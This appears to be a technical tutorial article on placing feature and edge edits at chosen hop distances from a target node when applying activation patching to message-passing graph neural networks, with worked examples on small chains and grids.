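# Placing graph edits by hop distance from the target node when patching activations in graph neural networks

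## Message passing, activation patching and the hop-distance rule

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. The nodes and edges may be the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or scientific papers and the citations between them. Each node has a list of numbers, its features, and the network uses the features and edges to make predictions, such as the topic of a paper or the electric charge on an atom. Many of these networks use message passing. In each layer, every node updates its state from its own previous state and those of its neighbours.

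Activation patching is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computation. A researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Most of this work concerns language models, where the two inputs differ by a word or so. In a message-passing network, the inputs differ by an edge or by one node's features. The node whose prediction is under study is called the target node, and its hop distance from the edit determines the earliest layer at which the edit can affect it.

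No published study appears to vary the hop distance between graph edits and the target node systematically to design patching experiments. *MINAR* (2026) applies circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network behind a given behaviour, to graph networks, but it addresses a different question. The consequences of distance for patching therefore have to be worked out mostly from the networks' arithmetic.

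### The layer update

Write $h_v^{(\ell)}$ for the state of node $v$ after layer $\ell$. Layer 0 is the input, so $h_v^{(0)}$ is simply the features of $v$. Every later layer computes

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = U\left(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\{h_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, AGG combines their states without regard to order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and $U$ is a learned function that all nodes share. $L$ is the number of such layers.

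The graph convolutional network is a well-known special case. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, write its update as

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l-1)}W^{(l-1)} + b^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Row $v$ of the matrix $H$ holds the state of node $v$, $W$ and $b$ are trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with ones added on the diagonal, so that each node's update includes its own state, and rescaled by how many neighbours each node has. An entry of $\hat{A}$ is zero unless the two nodes share an edge or are the same node, so one multiplication by $\hat{A}$ moves information across at most one edge.

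For example, suppose four nodes form a chain, t–a–b–c, with t as the target. Each node holds one number, and the update adds a node's number to those of its neighbours, without weights.

| Node | Edges from t | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

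The target t ends at 6, which is the sum of twice t's starting number, twice a's and once b's, with nothing from c. If c starts at 10 instead of 3, b changes at layer 1 (12 instead of 5) and a changes at layer 2 (18 instead of 11), but t is still 6 after layer 2. The change would reach t only at a third layer, where t would be 24 instead of 17.

### Receptive field and arrival layer

The hop distance between two nodes is the number of edges on a shortest path between them. The receptive field of the target is the set of input nodes that can affect its output; in the chain with two layers, it is t, a and b. Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Enough*, proves a general limit on the receptive field. In a one-hop step, a node reads the states of its direct neighbours. If information can pass through at most $T$ successive one-hop steps between the input features and a prediction, and all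 other operations act on one node at a time, then the output at a node is independent of every input more than $T$ hops away. In a plain message-passing network, $T$ equals the number of layers, $L$.

The proof is by induction. Let $D_k(v)$ be the set of input nodes that can affect the state of $v$ after $k$ layers.

1. At layer 0 a node holds only its own features, so $D_0(v) = \{v\}$, and everything in that set is 0 hops from $v$.
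2. Suppose that after $k$ layers, for every node $w$, the set $D_k(w)$ contains only nodes within $k$ hops of $w$.
3. Layer $k+1$ at $v$ reads only the layer-$k$ states of $v$ and its neighbours, so $D_{k+1}(v)$ lies inside the union of their sets $D_k(w)$. Each such $w$ is at most one hop from $v$. Anything within $k$ hops of $w$ is therefore within $k+1$ hops of $v$.

Applying the third step $L$ times gives the result. Bianchi adds that residual connections (which add a node's earlier state back in), nonlinear functions and parallel branches do not enlarge the radius, because they only transform or combine dependencies that a node already has. Parallel branches matter only when a later cross-node operation reads their combined output. Any operation that connects distant nodes directly, such as global attention or a virtual node joined to all the others, breaks the assumption.

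The induction's bound holds at every layer, and for patching these intermediate steps are more useful than the conclusion. If an edit changes the features of one node at distance $r$, the target's state is the same in both runs at layers 0 to $r-1$. Layer $r$, the arrival layer, is the first at which it can differ. The induction assumes the edges are fixed, so an edit that adds or deletes an edge needs a separate argument. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Robustness Certificates* that added edges can enlarge a receptive field.

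Published versions of this rule count layers differently. Schuchardt and colleagues give a $k$-layer network a $k$-hop neighbourhood, while Zügner and Günnemann give an $L$-layer network a neighbourhood of $L-1$ hops. Both are right, because Zügner and Günnemann call the input features layer 1, so their network makes only $L-1$ updates, from layer 2 to layer $L$. Someone who applies their formula to a network where $L$ is the number of updates will place the edge of the receptive field one hop too close to the target node and mistake a real effect at distance $L$ for a bug.

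Counting the operations that cross an edge is safer than counting what a paper or code library calls a "layer". An encoder or prediction head that works on each node separately adds no hops. Some designs apply a polynomial of the connectivity matrix in a single layer, and a polynomial of degree 20 reaches 20 hops.

Both groups used the rule to compute certificates, which guarantee that no permitted tampering with the graph can change a prediction. Zügner and Günnemann used locality to cut the network down to the target's neighbourhood before computing anything. Schuchardt and colleagues used it to account for an attacker having to use the same tampered graph against many targets at once, and on the Citeseer citation dataset the average number of feature changes they could certify rose from 7 to 351.

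### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the sentence openings "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Here, the Colosseum sentence is the clean input and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and stores its internal states, then runs it on the corrupted input and records the output. In a third run, the researcher uses the corrupted input again but replaces one state with the stored clean one, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the replaced state held information about which landmark the sentence names.

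Activation patching is precise because the two inputs are nearly identical. Both are in English and ask for a location, so the parts of the model that deal with those facts behave similarly in the two runs and contribute little to the difference between them. The older technique of setting a state to zero disturbs everything that the state contributes to.

Copying clean states into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, while copying corrupted states into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean states were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. When a behaviour needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. When either component suffices, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not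 break it.

Graphs easily produce this situation. Suppose four nodes form a square, so that the edited node c reaches the target t by two equally short routes, one through a and one through b. At each layer, every node takes the maximum of its own value and its neighbours' values. All nodes start at 0 in the clean graph, and the corrupted graph differs only in that c starts at 5. In the corrupted run, a and b both hold 5 after one layer, and t holds 5 after two. Restoring only a to its clean value at layer 1 leaves t at 5, because t still receives 5 from b. Corrupting only a at layer 1 of the clean run raises t from 0 to 5. A researcher who ran only the first test, denoising, would conclude that a does not matter.

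To compare results across pairs, researchers put the change on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is a single number taken from the output of the run it is named after. In the sentence example, it could be the model's raw score (logit) for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". With made-up values of 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean output. The formula works with any scalar. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies it to the numerical prediction of a model for tabular data, and it works equally well with a node's predicted charge or the margin between its scores for two classes.

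Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the normalised value as typically lying between 0 and 1. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that it can fall outside this range and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly equal, since the denominator is then close to zero. This matters more for graphs than for sentences because an edit outside the receptive field makes the denominator exactly zero, which leaves the score undefined at every site (a site is one node's state at one layer, which is what a patch replaces).

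### Distance in place of token position

Patching in language models relies on a grid of layers and token positions, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The pseudo-code in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) copies the clean state at a given layer and position into the same layer and position of the corrupted run. The two sentences therefore have to line up token by token, so Zhang and Nanda swap in words of equal token length. The results form a map of layers against positions, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) computes such a map for every example.

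Node numbering is arbitrary, and renumbering the nodes of a graph does not change any prediction. This is harmless within one pair of graphs, because both contain the same nodes, so node b at layer 1 in one run corresponds to node b at layer 1 in the other. It becomes a problem when a researcher wants to combine many pairs. In sentences built from one template, the fifth token can be the second name every time, but node 17 in one molecule does not correspond to node 17 in the next.

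Hop distance from the target provides the missing axis. Every node with a path to the target has a hop distance, so results from differently shaped graphs can go on a single map of distance against layer. The axis is coarse, since thirty nodes may be at distance 3 and an average over them can hide the one that matters. Bianchi makes the same point about his own distance-based measurements, which group all inputs at a given distance.

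But hop distance also sets a lower limit on the layer at which an edit can reach the target node. An edit seven hops away cannot reach it before layer 7. Token position gives no useful limit of this kind in an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because the last token can draw on every earlier token in the first layer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients of a patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, a site or set of sites, and a metric. On a graph, choosing the corrupted input includes choosing how far out to put the edit, and that choice commits the researcher to a prediction before any patch has run. Take the chain again and let the corrupted graph have 4 at b, two hops from the target, instead of 0. The target's output is 6 in the clean run and 10 in the corrupted run. At layer 1 the target holds 3 in both, so patching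 it there replaces 3 with 3 and the effect is exactly 0. Patching a at layer 1 replaces 7 with 3, the output returns to 6, and the effect is 1. (Which sites can carry an edit at each layer follows from the same counting.)

A sweep over layers tests the prediction of zero and can reveal a problem before the researcher interprets the results. If the target's own state shows an effect at layer 1 for that two-hop edit, beyond rounding error, then the layer count is off, the code copied the wrong node's state, the distance calculation missed an edge, or some step in the network is not local.

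Language-model researchers usually have to rely on plausibility to judge whether a patch is working correctly. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that single-layer patches in one model, StableLM-2 1.6B, restored the full effect or more at every layer, even the earliest, with a mean of 1.38 on control queries. The paper treats this as a sign of a faulty patch and excludes the model from interpretation. The exclusion is probably right, although one of the paper's two reasons, that recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1, conflicts with what Barez and colleagues describe. The similar recovery across layers is better evidence. Knowing the first layer at which the input change could affect the target would have made the test more conclusive, because a single non-zero score at the target before that layer would show that something is wrong.

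Only an effect before the arrival layer would refute the prediction. A zero effect at or after that layer is consistent with it, because the induction establishes only which inputs can matter. A trained network may not use every distance it can reach, as Bianchi found in several networks.

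## Changing one node's features at a chosen distance

The simplest edit, a feature swap, replaces one node's features and leaves every edge unchanged. A path of nine nodes is enough to work out what it can do. The nodes are numbered from −2 to 6, with the target at 0, so the absolute value of a node's number is its hop distance from the target. The network has four layers (L = 4), and at each layer every node adds its neighbours' values to its own.

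Suppose that node 2 starts one higher in the corrupted graph than in the clean graph. This network only adds, so the difference between the two runs does not depend on the starting values. It spreads as follows:

| Layer | −2 | −1 | 0 (target) | 1 | 2 (edited) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
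| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The target's state is the same in both runs at layers 0 and 1 and first differs at layer 2, which equals the hop distance r. If the edit were at node 4, the target's column would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. In a trained network, the non-zero entries would have different values, and some might be zero, but every entry outside the triangle would still be zero.

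Software that keeps a network's predictions up to date on a changing graph computes much the same table. *RIPPLE++* (Naman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. When the network aggregates by summing, each changed node sends its neighbours its new state minus its old one. A change to one node's features spreads one hop per layer, up to L hops. The graphs are directed, so a change passes only to nodes that receive messages from the changed node. On such a graph, r must be the length of the shortest path from the edited node to the target, following the direction of messages. The path back may have a different length or may not exist.

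### Which sites can carry the effect

The path has 45 sites (nine nodes at five layers, counting the input as a layer), and the edit at node 2 changes 25 of them. Most of those 25 cannot affect the target's output. For example, node 6 changes at layer 4, but that is the last layer, so the change cannot travel back to the target.

A site has to meet two conditions to carry the effect. First, the edit must have had time to reach it, so node $v$ can differ at layer $\ell$ only if it is within $\ell$ hops of the edited node $e$. Second, the site must have time to reach the target $t$. The remaining $L-\ell$ layers are themselves a message-passing network whose inputs are the states at layer $\ell$, so the target can depend only on states within $L-\ell$ hops. Writing $d$ for hop distance, the conditions are

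$$d(v,e)\le \ell \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(v,t)\le L-\ell$$

The table below lists the sites that satisfy both. The figures in brackets are the normalised effects of restoring each site alone in the additive network.

| Layer | Edit at node 4 (r = 4) | Edit at node 2 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | node 4 (1.0) | node 2 (1.0) |
| 1 | node 3 (1.0) | node 1 (0.6), node 2 (0.3), node 3 (0.1) |
| 2 | node 2 (1.0) | node 0 (0.3), node 1 (0.4), node 2 (0.3) |
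| 3 | node 1 (1.0) | node −1 (0.1), node 0 (0.3), node 1 (0.6) |
| 4 | node 0 (1.0) | node 0 (1.0) |

There are five sites for r = 4, one per layer, and eleven for r = 2. Two of the eleven lie outside the direct route between the edited node and the target. One is at node 3, where part of the change has moved away from the target but has three layers left to return. The other is at node −1, which part of the change reaches at layer 3 after passing the target, before returning at layer 4. If the path ended at the target and the edited node, these two sites would not exist and the count would be nine.

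The effects can be found by counting routes to the target. Node 1 at layer 1 differs by 1, and there are six three-step routes from it to the target if a step may stay in place, so it contributes 6 of the total difference of 10. The effects within each layer add up to 1 because the network is linear. In a trained network they might not add up to 1, but restoring every site in a layer together still recovers the clean output exactly.

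*Incremental GNN Embedding Computation on Streaming Graphs* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, separating the paths along which an update spreads from the rest of the L-hop neighbourhood, where the stored states are still valid. Wang and colleagues changed 0.1% of a graph's edges at a time and found that 65% to 95% of the work in full recomputation was on the valid part. In a patching experiment, those valid states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, so a patch there replaces a state with itself. Wang and colleagues need only the first condition because their system has to update every prediction that changes. A patching experiment has a single target, so the second condition removes many more sites (14 of the 25 in the example).

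### Slack and localisation

Slack is L − r, the number of layers left after the edit can first reach the target. With no slack, the change has to move one hop closer to the target at every layer. Adding the two conditions gives $d(v,e)+d(v,t)\le L$, and no route through $v$ can be shorter than r. So when r = L, only nodes on a shortest path qualify, each at exactly one layer.

With slack, the change can stay at a node for extra layers or take a detour. A node $v$ can then carry the effect at $L-d(v,e)-d(v,t)+1$ different layers, if that number is positive. Each unit of slack adds one layer for every node on the direct route, and with enough slack, nodes off the route can carry the effect too. On the nine-node path, the count rises from 5 sites at r = 4 to 8 at r = 3, 11 at r = 2 and 12 at r = 1. An edit at distance L therefore localises the effect best, in that it leaves the fewest sites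 where the effect could be.

On a path, though, this precision comes entirely from the geometry. If the edit changes the output, restoring any of the five sites must give an effect of exactly 1, whatever the network has learned, because nothing else at that layer can carry the change to the target. Noising any one of the five must likewise break the clean output completely. The result is therefore a good test of the patching code but provides almost no information about the model. An r = 4 experiment becomes informative when the researcher patches only a few of a state's numbers at a time, or when there is more than one route to the target.

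An edit with slack puts fewer constraints on when information moves between nodes. The split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at layer 1 depends on the additive update, and a trained network could instead keep the information at node 2 for two layers before sending it on. Patching can distinguish those cases, but the resulting map is harder to read. Smaller distances are also worth trying because the effect of an edit at distance L may be too weak to measure when it reaches the target.

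Real graphs branch, so slack leaves more sites to patch. Naman and colleagues found that, in a three-layer network, a single update affected 0.7% of the nodes in the Products graph (roughly 17,500 of 2.5 million), where the average node has about 50 edges. In a sparser graph of 169,000 nodes, with about seven edges per node, it affected 0.06%, or about 100 nodes. These counts reflect only the first condition. The second reduces them, but a few layers of slack on a dense graph can still leave too many sites to patch one by one.

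### Running the experiment

1. Count L, the number of updates that read neighbours, and find every node's hop distance from the target. Choose an edited node at distance r, starting with r = L, and a second one at distance L + 1 as a control.
2. Replace the edited node's features with values that could occur in real data, and change nothing else.
3. Run both graphs and store every state. For each node and layer, record the largest absolute difference between the two runs in any entry of the state.
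4. Confirm that the difference is zero at every site more than $\ell$ hops from the edit at layer $\ell$. For the target, this means every layer before r.
5. Check that the target's final output differs. If it does, patch the sites that satisfy both conditions, one at a time, along with a few that do not, where the effect should be zero.

The second step needs care because the type of corruption can affect the results. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to its tokens and swapping in other real tokens. When they patched feed-forward blocks in a test of factual recall, noise produced peaks two to five times as high, and a clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared with real tokens. They do not call the noise results illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks real tokens gave clearer results. For a graph, the closest counterpart to a real token is another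 valid value, such as a different class label or atom type. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that setting internal states to zero or to an average may take the model too far from any state it could produce, which is a similar argument for copying them from a second run instead.

An edit to one node can accidentally change the features of others. Some molecular datasets give each atom its distance from the molecule's centre of mass, a feature that Bianchi removed because it carries global information. Replacing a carbon atom with a heavier one and then rebuilding the features would shift the centre of mass, changing every atom's features. Editing the stored feature values directly avoids this.

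The fifth step guards against changes that stop before they reach the target. In a network that takes the maximum over neighbours, changing a value that was not the maximum has no effect unless the new value exceeds the maximum. Naman and colleagues give the example of a node that holds 5 while a neighbour's value falls from 4 to 2. The node stays at 5, so it passes on no change. Wu, Li and Mitra (2023), in *InkStream*, measured the effect of edge changes in networks that use the minimum or maximum. With 100 changes to the Cora and Yelp graphs, on average only 3% of the nodes that could have changed did so. A researcher who patches such a network may have to try several replacement values before one affects the target.

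### The control at distance L + 1

On the nine-node path with four layers, the control edit goes at node 5. The target's state must then be identical in the two runs at every layer. This makes the normalised effect undefined, so the comparison has to use the raw difference. Checking that some other states changed is also useful. Node 1 is four hops from node 5 and can differ at layer 4, as it does in the additive network. If node 1 differs between the runs but the target does not, the researcher knows that the edit was made and that its effect stopped where it should.

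If the target's state does differ, one possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales states using averages over many nodes. Wu and colleagues exclude it from their system because, with it, a change would no longer spread only along edges. In evaluation mode, batch normalisation normally uses averages saved during training, which avoids the problem.

The "exactly zero" result holds in exact arithmetic, and often on a computer too. A feature swap leaves the graph's structure unchanged, so a deterministic program performs the same additions in the same order in both runs, and the target's numbers match to the last digit. Some GPU routines add messages in an order that varies from run to run, which can leave small rounding differences. Running the clean graph twice shows their size. For a sense of scale, in Bianchi's comparison of whole and cropped molecules, predictions that should have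 been equal in a three-layer network agreed to within $1.2\times10^{-7}$.

Bianchi also ran the nearest published equivalent of this control. In his copying task, one node on a path has to output the class label stored at a marked source node, and he replaced the source's label at distances from 2 to 40 hops. Stable-ChebNet, a model that can reach 20 hops, predicted the new label 95.5% of the time at distance 20 and 20.4% of the time at distance 30, which is about chance for five labels. On unmodified graphs, its accuracy fell from 95.4% at distance 20 to 20.0% at distance 21. This drop matches the rule, but chance-level accuracy is weaker evidence that the source is out of reach than identical states would be, because a network that can reach the source but doesn't use its label also scores at chance. These tests change inputs and measure outputs without patching any internal states.

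### Several shortest paths

When two or more shortest paths connect the edit to the target, an edit at distance L has more than one site in some layers. For example, in a three-by-three grid with the target and the edit in opposite corners, the two are four hops apart. Six shortest paths join them, and together these use all nine nodes. With L = 4, the layers have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 sites. The three sites at layer 2 are the centre of the grid and the two remaining corners. Four of the six paths go through the centre and one goes through each corner, so in the additive network, restoring one site at a time gives an effect of 4/6 for the centre and 1/6 for each corner.

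Here patching can show whether a trained network favours one route. One route can also mask another, as in the four-node square, so it makes sense to restore all the sites of a layer together first and then split the group. Restoring them all must give an effect of 1. If restoring each site alone gives 0, the routes are redundant.

Patching can show whether a network relies more on one kind of route only if the routes differ in their features or connections. The two outer corners in the middle of the grid are mirror images. If the features on the two sides also match, any message-passing network computes the same states for both corners, so patching either one has the same effect.

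### Networks that drop a node's own state

Some networks update a node from its neighbours alone, so information moves to a neighbouring node at every layer. On a path, it alternates between odd and even positions, so an edit at distance r can reach the target only at layers r, r + 2, r + 4 and so on. In an additive network of this kind, the edit at node 2 changes the target by 0, 0, 1, 0 and 4 at layers 0 to 4. Only eight of the eleven sites can still carry the effect.

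An edit at node 3 changes the target's activation at layer 3 but not at layer 4. The final output is the same in both runs, even though node 3 is within the receptive field. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the network does not use information from three hops away. Choosing r so that L − r is even avoids the problem, and r = L always meets this condition.

The alternation holds on any graph without odd cycles, which includes trees and molecules whose rings all have six atoms. A five-membered ring breaks it if there are enough layers for information to travel around the ring. Keeping a node's own state also breaks it, whether the update does this directly or the graph has a self-loop (an edge from a node to itself). The self-loop may be in the data instead of the layer's code. Wang and colleagues write the graph convolutional update as a sum over neighbours only, but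 their example graph contains an explicit edge from node 4 to node 4. Checking for self-loops therefore requires inspecting the graph as the network receives it.

A weaker form of the effect appears in one of Bianchi's trained models, which runs 20 updates on a path without self-loops. Each update multiplies the neighbours' combined values by a coefficient $a$ and adds back a share $1-|a|$ of the original input. After 20 updates, information that has moved at every step has weight $a^{20}$. For the largest coefficient, 0.9994446, that is about 0.989, which leaves 0.011 for all shorter walks together. Twenty steps on a path end at an even distance from the start, and the model's accuracy beyond its training distances peaked at even distances. Changing the number of updates to 19 or 21, with the trained parameters fixed, removed those peaks. Information from odd distances was weaker but not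 cut off, because each update adds back some of the input.

### Networks that read the features again

MP-SSM, another model in Bianchi's comparison, also adds the encoded features at each of its 20 updates. This repeated input complicates patching because if a researcher restores the edited node's state at one layer, the next update adds the edited features again.

Suppose every node on the nine-node path adds its starting value again at each layer, with the edit at node 2 as before. The difference at the target after four layers is then 14. The original copy contributes 10, the copy added at layer 1 contributes 3, and the copy added at layer 2 contributes 1. Later copies have too few layers left to reach the target. Restoring node 2 at layer 0 removes only the first 10, an effect of 0.71. Restoring every node at layer 1 gives 13/14, or 0.93, and restoring every node does not recover the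 clean output until layer 2. The arrival layer and the list of eleven sites are unchanged, but patching a full layer no longer guarantees an effect of 1.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) treats a model as a graph of computations, separate from the input graph, in which each quantity has arrows to the quantities that use it. Patching a vertex replaces its value for all the quantities that use it, while patching an edge replaces it for only one of them. Restoring the features as a vertex would undo the edit, but restoring them for one update at a time shows which copy mattered. In the example, the effects are 10/14, 3/14, 1/14, 0 and 0.

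Some networks also store information outside the node states. GatedGCN, for example, keeps a separate state for each direction of every edge and carries it from layer to layer. Restoring all the node states at one layer can leave the edit's effects in those edge states, so they need to be treated as patching sites too.

Neither complication affects an edit at distance L. A copy of the features added at layer 1 has only L − 1 layers left, so it cannot cover L hops. Information held in an edge state for even one layer cannot reach the target by the last layer.

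## Adding or deleting an edge

An edge flip adds an absent edge or deletes an existing one, and leaves every node's features as they were. The clean and corrupted runs therefore start from identical states at layer 0. They can first differ at layer 1, when the nodes at the ends of the edge receive one message more or one fewer. Because of this, an edge flip usually reaches the target one layer later than a feature swap at the same place. It is also harder to undo by patching, because the network uses its edges again at every layer. (The edges here belong to the input graph, not to the graph of computations that *MINAR* and other work on circuit discovery examine.)

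Naman and colleagues illustrate how an edge flip spreads with a directed graph of five nodes, A to E, and a two-layer network that sums incoming messages. Adding an edge from C to A changes only A at layer 1, because no other node receives a new message. A sends messages to B and D, so A, B and D all change at layer 2. C and E don't change at either layer, although a third layer would change C, because B sends messages to it. Deleting the edge afterwards affects the same nodes at the same layers.

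If C's features change instead, C differs at layer 0, and A and D, which both receive messages from C, differ at layer 1. D therefore changes one layer earlier than it does after the edge flip.

### The arrival layer

In an undirected graph, messages pass both ways along an edge, so both endpoints can change at layer 1. The endpoint distance $q$ is the number of hops from the target to the nearer endpoint.

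1. At layer 0, no state differs between the runs.
2. At layer 1, every node other than the two endpoints has the same neighbours with the same features as before, so only the endpoints can differ.
3. After that, a difference moves at most one hop per layer. At layer $\ell$, only nodes within $\ell-1$ hops of an endpoint can differ.

If the target is $q$ hops from the edge's nearer endpoint, the arrival layer is $q+1$. The same count replaces the first of the two site conditions for feature swaps, and the second is unchanged.

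Step 2 holds for sum, mean and attention aggregation. A mean divides by the receiving node's number of neighbours. Attention exponentiates a score for each neighbour and divides by the total over the receiving node's neighbours. In both cases, the flip changes the weight of every message into an endpoint but not the weights at other nodes.

The value of $q$ is the same in the clean and corrupted graphs, so the researcher can measure it on either one. A path from the target that crosses the flipped edge must reach one endpoint before crossing, and stopping there gives a shorter path to an endpoint. The shortest path to the nearer endpoint therefore never uses the flipped edge. The distance to the farther endpoint, however, can differ greatly between the two graphs.

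In a directed graph, $q$ is the distance to the target along the direction of messages, counted only from the edge's receiving node. In the five-node example, A is one hop from D, so $q=1$ and D changes at layer 2.

The most distant edge that can affect the target has $q=L-1$. On the nine-node path with four layers, deleting the edge between nodes 3 and 4 can change the target at layer 4, but deleting the edge between nodes 4 and 5 cannot, even though node 4's features can affect the target. The control edit for an edge flip therefore goes at $q=L$.

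Under mean aggregation, adding an edge gives an endpoint a new message and reduces the weight of its existing ones. Suppose a node averages two neighbours with states 4 and 8, giving 6. A third neighbour with state 0 adds nothing to the sum, but it lowers the mean to 4 because the other two messages now count for less. A new neighbour whose state equals the current mean would change nothing at that layer. *Pair-Centric Graph Rewiring for Over-Squashing via Optimal Transport-Guided Communication Alignment* (2026), which studies where to add edges so that distant nodes can communicate better, derives a formula with the same two parts. For a given pair of nodes, the formula subtracts what the endpoint's original neighbours lose from what the new paths contribute, and the connection between the pair strengthens only if the contribution is larger than the loss. A patching result for an added edge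 may therefore reflect the loss of old messages more than the arrival of a new one.

### The edge acts at every layer

A feature swap enters the network once, at layer 0, unless the network reads the features again, whereas a flipped edge carries a message at every layer. In Naman and colleagues' system, each node has a separate inbox for each layer. In a three-layer network, node C sends node A a message for all three inboxes, even though C's own state has not changed at layer 0 or 1.

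This matters when a researcher patches a whole layer. The example here is a three-layer additive network on the chain t–a–b–c, with every node starting at 1. The corrupted graph lacks the edge between a and b, so $q=1$. The right-hand columns give the target's output when all the states in one layer are restored to their clean values and the corrupted run keeps its own edges.

| Layer | Clean states (t, a, b, c) | Corrupted states (t, a, b, c) | Output after patching | Normalised effect |
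|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 8, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 13, 21, 21, 13 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 13 | 1 |

Restoring layer 1 recovers only 40% of the difference, because layer 2 runs without the edge and produces wrong states again. To find when a full patch must succeed, treat the remaining $L-\ell$ layers as a shorter network that runs on the corrupted graph and takes the clean states as its input. The flip needs $q+1$ layers to reach the target. The output is therefore certain to match the clean run if $L-\ell\le q$, which gives

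$$\ell\ge L-q$$

Here $L-q=2$, which agrees with the table. If the target is itself an endpoint, $q=0$ and only a patch at the final layer has the guarantee. When $q=L-1$, only the edge's first message can reach the target, so restoring layer 1 is enough and the edit behaves like a single event. Edits at this distance are the easiest to start with.

### Whether to patch the edge list too

A researcher could restore the clean edges along with the clean states. If both are clean from some layer onwards, the rest of the computation is identical to the clean run, so the effect is 1 whatever the network has learned. This is useful mainly for checking the code.

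Restoring the edge in one layer at a time also shows which layers it matters in. In the chain, restoring it only in layer 1 or only in layer 2 raises the output from 8 to 10, an effect of 0.4. Restoring it only in layer 3 has no effect, because a message that crosses the edge in that layer cannot reach the target. In general, the edge can matter only in layers 1 to $L-q$.

The three effects add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 comes from a route that crosses the edge twice, from a to b in layer 1 and back in layer 2, so it exists only when the edge is present in both layers. Single-layer effects for an edge therefore need not sum to 1, even in a linear network like this one, unlike the effects of restoring each site in a layer for feature swaps, which did. Finding such routes would require restoring pairs of layers.

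One can also limit the corruption itself to layer 1 by deleting the edge there and keeping it in all later layers. Restoring every state at layer 1 then always recovers the clean output. In the chain, the corrupted output would be 10 instead of 8. However, the trained network has probably never run with edges that differ between layers, so its response may be weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves.

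The direction of patching matters too. Deleting the edge between a and b leaves b with no route to the target, so restoring b's clean state at any layer of the corrupted run has no effect, and denoising would make b look irrelevant. Noising patches the clean run, which still has the edge, and copying in b's corrupted state at layer 1 lowers the output from 13 to 12, a fifth of the total difference. A patch can test which states send information across an edge only if the run that receives the patch contains that edge, which means noising for a deletion and denoising for an addition.

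### Patched states the network never produces

Restoring a whole layer after a feature swap recreates the clean run exactly. If the edit instead adds or deletes an edge, the same patch combines states from one graph with the edges of another, and it may be impossible for any unpatched run to produce that combination.

In the corrupted graph of the chain example, t and a have no neighbours except each other. Each adds the same two numbers at every layer, so their states are equal from layer 1 onwards, whatever features they started with. Restoring layer 1 sets their states to 2 and 3, which no input could produce on this graph.

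*From Approximation to Emergence* lists such off-distribution states among the main risks of activation patching in general. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how often these states arise, though not in graph networks. They proved that patching individual numbers of a state will eventually create unnatural states for almost any shape of the natural distribution. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from a state at the disc's right edge and the second from a state at its top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc. The result applies to the finer patches that make feature swaps at distance $L$ informative. In experiments with three common intervention methods, they also found that patched states lay measurably further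 from the natural distribution than natural states did from one another.

They consider a divergence harmless to many claims if it does not affect the later computation. They call it "pernicious" if it activates normally inactive pathways, since these can produce the expected output for the wrong reason or change behaviour that the experiment does not measure. Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

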